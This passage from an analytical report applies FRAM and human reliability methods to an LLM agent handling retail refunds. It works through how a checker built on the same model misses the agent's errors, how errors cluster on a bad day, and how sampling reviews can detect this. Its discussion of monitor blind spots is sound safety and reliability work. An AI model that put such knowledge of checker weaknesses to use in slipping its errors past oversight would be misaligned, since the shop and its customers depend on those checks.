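For the fourth type proposed earlier, an analyst would also ask what the copies have in common. At the refund desk, they share a model, instructions, tools and order data, and any of these can push many decisions in the same direction. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested agents that had to apply ambiguous policies in simulated retail work. With each of the four models, agents with a "very helpful" persona denied customers' requests significantly less often than agents with a "direct" persona. The overall association was modest, at 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Instead of denying a request, agents might give a full or partial refund or pass the case on to someone else, depending on the model. A shop that changes one line about tone could therefore change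 how much it pays out, and the effect could differ after the next model update.

An analyst can represent all of this by direct description, which means ignoring types and recording each function's variability individually. But neither direct description nor overriding the technological default prompts the analyst to think of it.

| How the analyst classes deciding | What the analyst examines | What the analyst may miss | Likely recommendations |
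|---|---|---|---|
| Technological, by default | Outages, overload, faulty order data | Wrong decisions under normal conditions | Maintenance, a back-up for outages |
| Human | Workload, training, clarity of the policy | Mistakes that all copies share | A clearer policy, reviews of each copy's work |
| Organisational | New policies, new models, commercial pressure | Different answers to the same request on the same day | Tests before each change, a way to reverse it |
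| Fourth type | Variation between runs, shared causes, new versions | Ways in which this agent differs from the default | Samples across all copies, tests of the checker on the agent's own mistakes |
| Direct description | Whatever the team decides to measure | Whatever nobody thought to measure | Depends on the measurements |

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

The question of what is shared matters most for the checking function. In a month, the agent makes this many wrong decisions:

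10,000 × 0.05 = 500

Suppose the checker misses 10% of them. The number that get through is:

500 × 0.10 = 50

Now suppose the shop replaces this checker with one built on the same model as the agent. It tends to misread the policy in the same places and misses 60% of the wrong decisions:

500 × 0.60 = 300

The share of wrong decisions that reach the payment program rises from 0.5% to 3%, although the agent performs no worse. The program then pays the wrong amounts, as instructed.

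The shop could easily overlook this when it tests the new checker. If staff write obviously wrong decisions and mix them with correct ones, the checker may catch nine out of ten of the wrong ones. But it will often accept the agent's real mistakes, for the same reasons the agent made them. The test should use wrong decisions that the agent has made and that people have found without the checker.

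An analyst who keeps the technological default for deciding has no reason to do this calculation, because there should be few wrong decisions to catch. One who uses the human type might multiply 5% by 10% and expect 50 errors to get through, whichever checker the shop uses. Specialists in human reliability would not necessarily make the mistake of treating the two rates as independent. According to Kelly and Boring, the first technique that accounted for dependence between operators or tasks dates to 1967. One of their exercises assumes moderate dependence between a supervisor who reads out a procedure and the operator who carries it out.

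THERP, the method used in that exercise, has simple formulas for this. If a person would fail with probability N when working independently, "high" dependence on an earlier failure raises the probability to:

(1 + N) ÷ 2

With N at 10%, the result is 55%, so 275 of the 500 wrong decisions would get through, which is close to the 300 in the example. An analyst who treated the agent and the checker as two clerks with the same training could therefore get nearly the right answer, provided the analyst realised how strongly the two depend on each other.

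The shop should not assume that buying the checker from another company would solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* gives this remedy some support, since its models shared more errors if they had the same developer. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models as judges of other models' answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider, and that more accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors. The second study is more relevant here because judging answers is closer to what the checker does.

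Adding more checkers has the same weakness, because three models that misread the policy in the same way will all approve the same wrong refund. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes a filter that gives less weight to agreement between judges whose errors are correlated. The shop could also use other kinds of checks, such as a simple program that rejects any refund larger than the price paid and human review of a random sample. The program will only catch mistakes its designers foresaw, but it will not depend on the agent's interpretation of the policy.

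### When the errors come on the same day

Kelly and Boring tell their students that "machines don't have bad days—but humans do". They mean that equipment wears out over its life, while people's reliability changes during the day. Performance can drop much further across copies of a language-model agent than across a team of people, because the same fault may affect every copy.

If each of the 500 decisions in a day has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the expected number of errors and its standard deviation are:

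mean = 500 × 0.05 = 25

standard deviation = √(500 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.9

On about 95% of days, the desk would make between 15 and 35 errors. The person responsible for corrections could plan for that.

Now suppose that the error rate is 3% on nineteen days in twenty and 43% on the twentieth. On the bad day, for example, somebody may have added a holiday returns rule to the instructions that every copy applies to the wrong goods. An ordinary day brings 500 × 0.03 = 15 errors and the bad day brings 500 × 0.43 = 215. The average is the same as before:

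mean = (0.95 × 15) + (0.05 × 215) = 25

The variance has two parts. One comes from the difference between ordinary and bad days:

0.95 × (15 − 25)² + 0.05 × (215 − 25)² = 1,900

The other comes from chance within each day:

0.95 × (500 × 0.03 × 0.97) + 0.05 × (500 × 0.43 × 0.57) ≈ 20

The standard deviation is therefore √1,920, or about 44, nine times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. The correlation between any two decisions on the same day is only 0.16, but it has a large effect because there are 500 decisions.

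A monthly report would not show the difference. Nineteen ordinary days and one bad day produce (19 × 15) + 215 = 500 errors, the same number expected from independent errors at 5%. But suppose the shop learns of every error and its staff can correct 40 a day. With independent errors, they almost always finish the day's work. After the bad day they have 175 left over, and since 15 new ones arrive each day, they need seven more working days to catch up. In FRAM terms, one day's variation upstream makes the output of the correction function late for over a week.

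Clustering also makes short tests misleading. A team that tests the agent for one day will probably choose an ordinary day and find about 15 errors in 500 decisions. If it treats those errors as independent, it will calculate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5% to 4.5%, which excludes the true average of 5%. Testing more decisions on the same day would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. The test would have to run for 59 days to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad day.

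Once the desk is open, checking regular samples is a safeguard that takes less work. A person who reviews 20 random decisions every day and raises an alarm if at least four are wrong would detect about 99% of bad days, with a false alarm on about 0.3% of ordinary ones. Reviewing 100 of Friday's decisions each week takes the same amount of work but would miss any bad day earlier in the week. An analyst who treats errors as independent has little reason to prefer either schedule, because both estimate a steady error rate equally well.

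The bad day and the shared blind spot are worse in combination. Suppose the same-model checker also misapplies the new holiday rule, so it misses all 200 of the additional errors on the bad day. Suppose it misses a third of the other 300 errors in the month. The total is still 300:

200 + (300 ÷ 3) = 300

On an ordinary day, this checker correctly rejects 10 wrong decisions and lets 5 through. On the bad day it also rejects 10 but lets 205 through. A manager who watched the number of rejections would see nothing unusual. To notice the problem, the shop needs someone or something that does not read the rule the same way.

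### What a careful analyst would find anyway

Many of these differences depend on how carefully the analyst works rather than on the label. Anyone who reads a few hundred of the agent's decisions will find that some are wrong, whatever type the function has. The analyst will also find the poor refund policy, because a FRAM analysis includes describing what controls each function. Hollnagel recommends that analysts prepare for interviews by looking at the turnover of staff, equipment and procedures, and at major changes to the function. An analyst who does this should learn about a new model, whichever type they chose.

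The analyst can also show what the agent and the checker share by coupling a background function, such as "to choose the model and write the instructions", to both deciding and checking. Carlucci and colleagues used this approach to find a pattern they call correlated control drift, in which several safeguards weaken together as exceptions pile up and monitoring rules that never fire disappear. Their override of the technological default was enough for this, without a new type.

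Patriarca and colleagues give a way to quantify such a shared condition. Each condition in a scenario gets a value of 1, 2 or 4, where 4 means a strong effect on variability, and each function gets a sensitivity between 0 and 1. A function's variability score is then multiplied by the average of value × sensitivity over all the conditions, or by 1 if that average is lower. If "unsuitable instructions" is the only condition and has the value 4, and both deciding and checking have a sensitivity of 1, both scores quadruple. Paying has a sensitivity of 0, so its score does not change. This method represents a bad day, when deciding and checking both become more variable, reasonably well, but it does not show that the checker misses the same decisions that the agent gets wrong, because each function still has its own probability distribution. The analyst would have to estimate that overlap separately.

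The label has the most influence early in the analysis, when the team decides where to spend its time. Only the technological default gives the team a reason not to read the agent's decisions at all. The human and organisational types at least lead the team to read them, and what these types leave out is easier to add. An analyst who used either type and also asked what the copies and the checker have in common would reach most of the recommendations that a fourth type would produce.

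However, analysts can easily forget that question because it seldom comes up in the same form with people. A manager who hires ten clerks does not normally ask whether all ten will misread the same sentence at the same time. A fourth type would put the question on the analyst's list by default, which would most help teams that are short of time or new to agents. The analyst should also ask it about the payment program, because a faulty update could make the program pay every customer twice.
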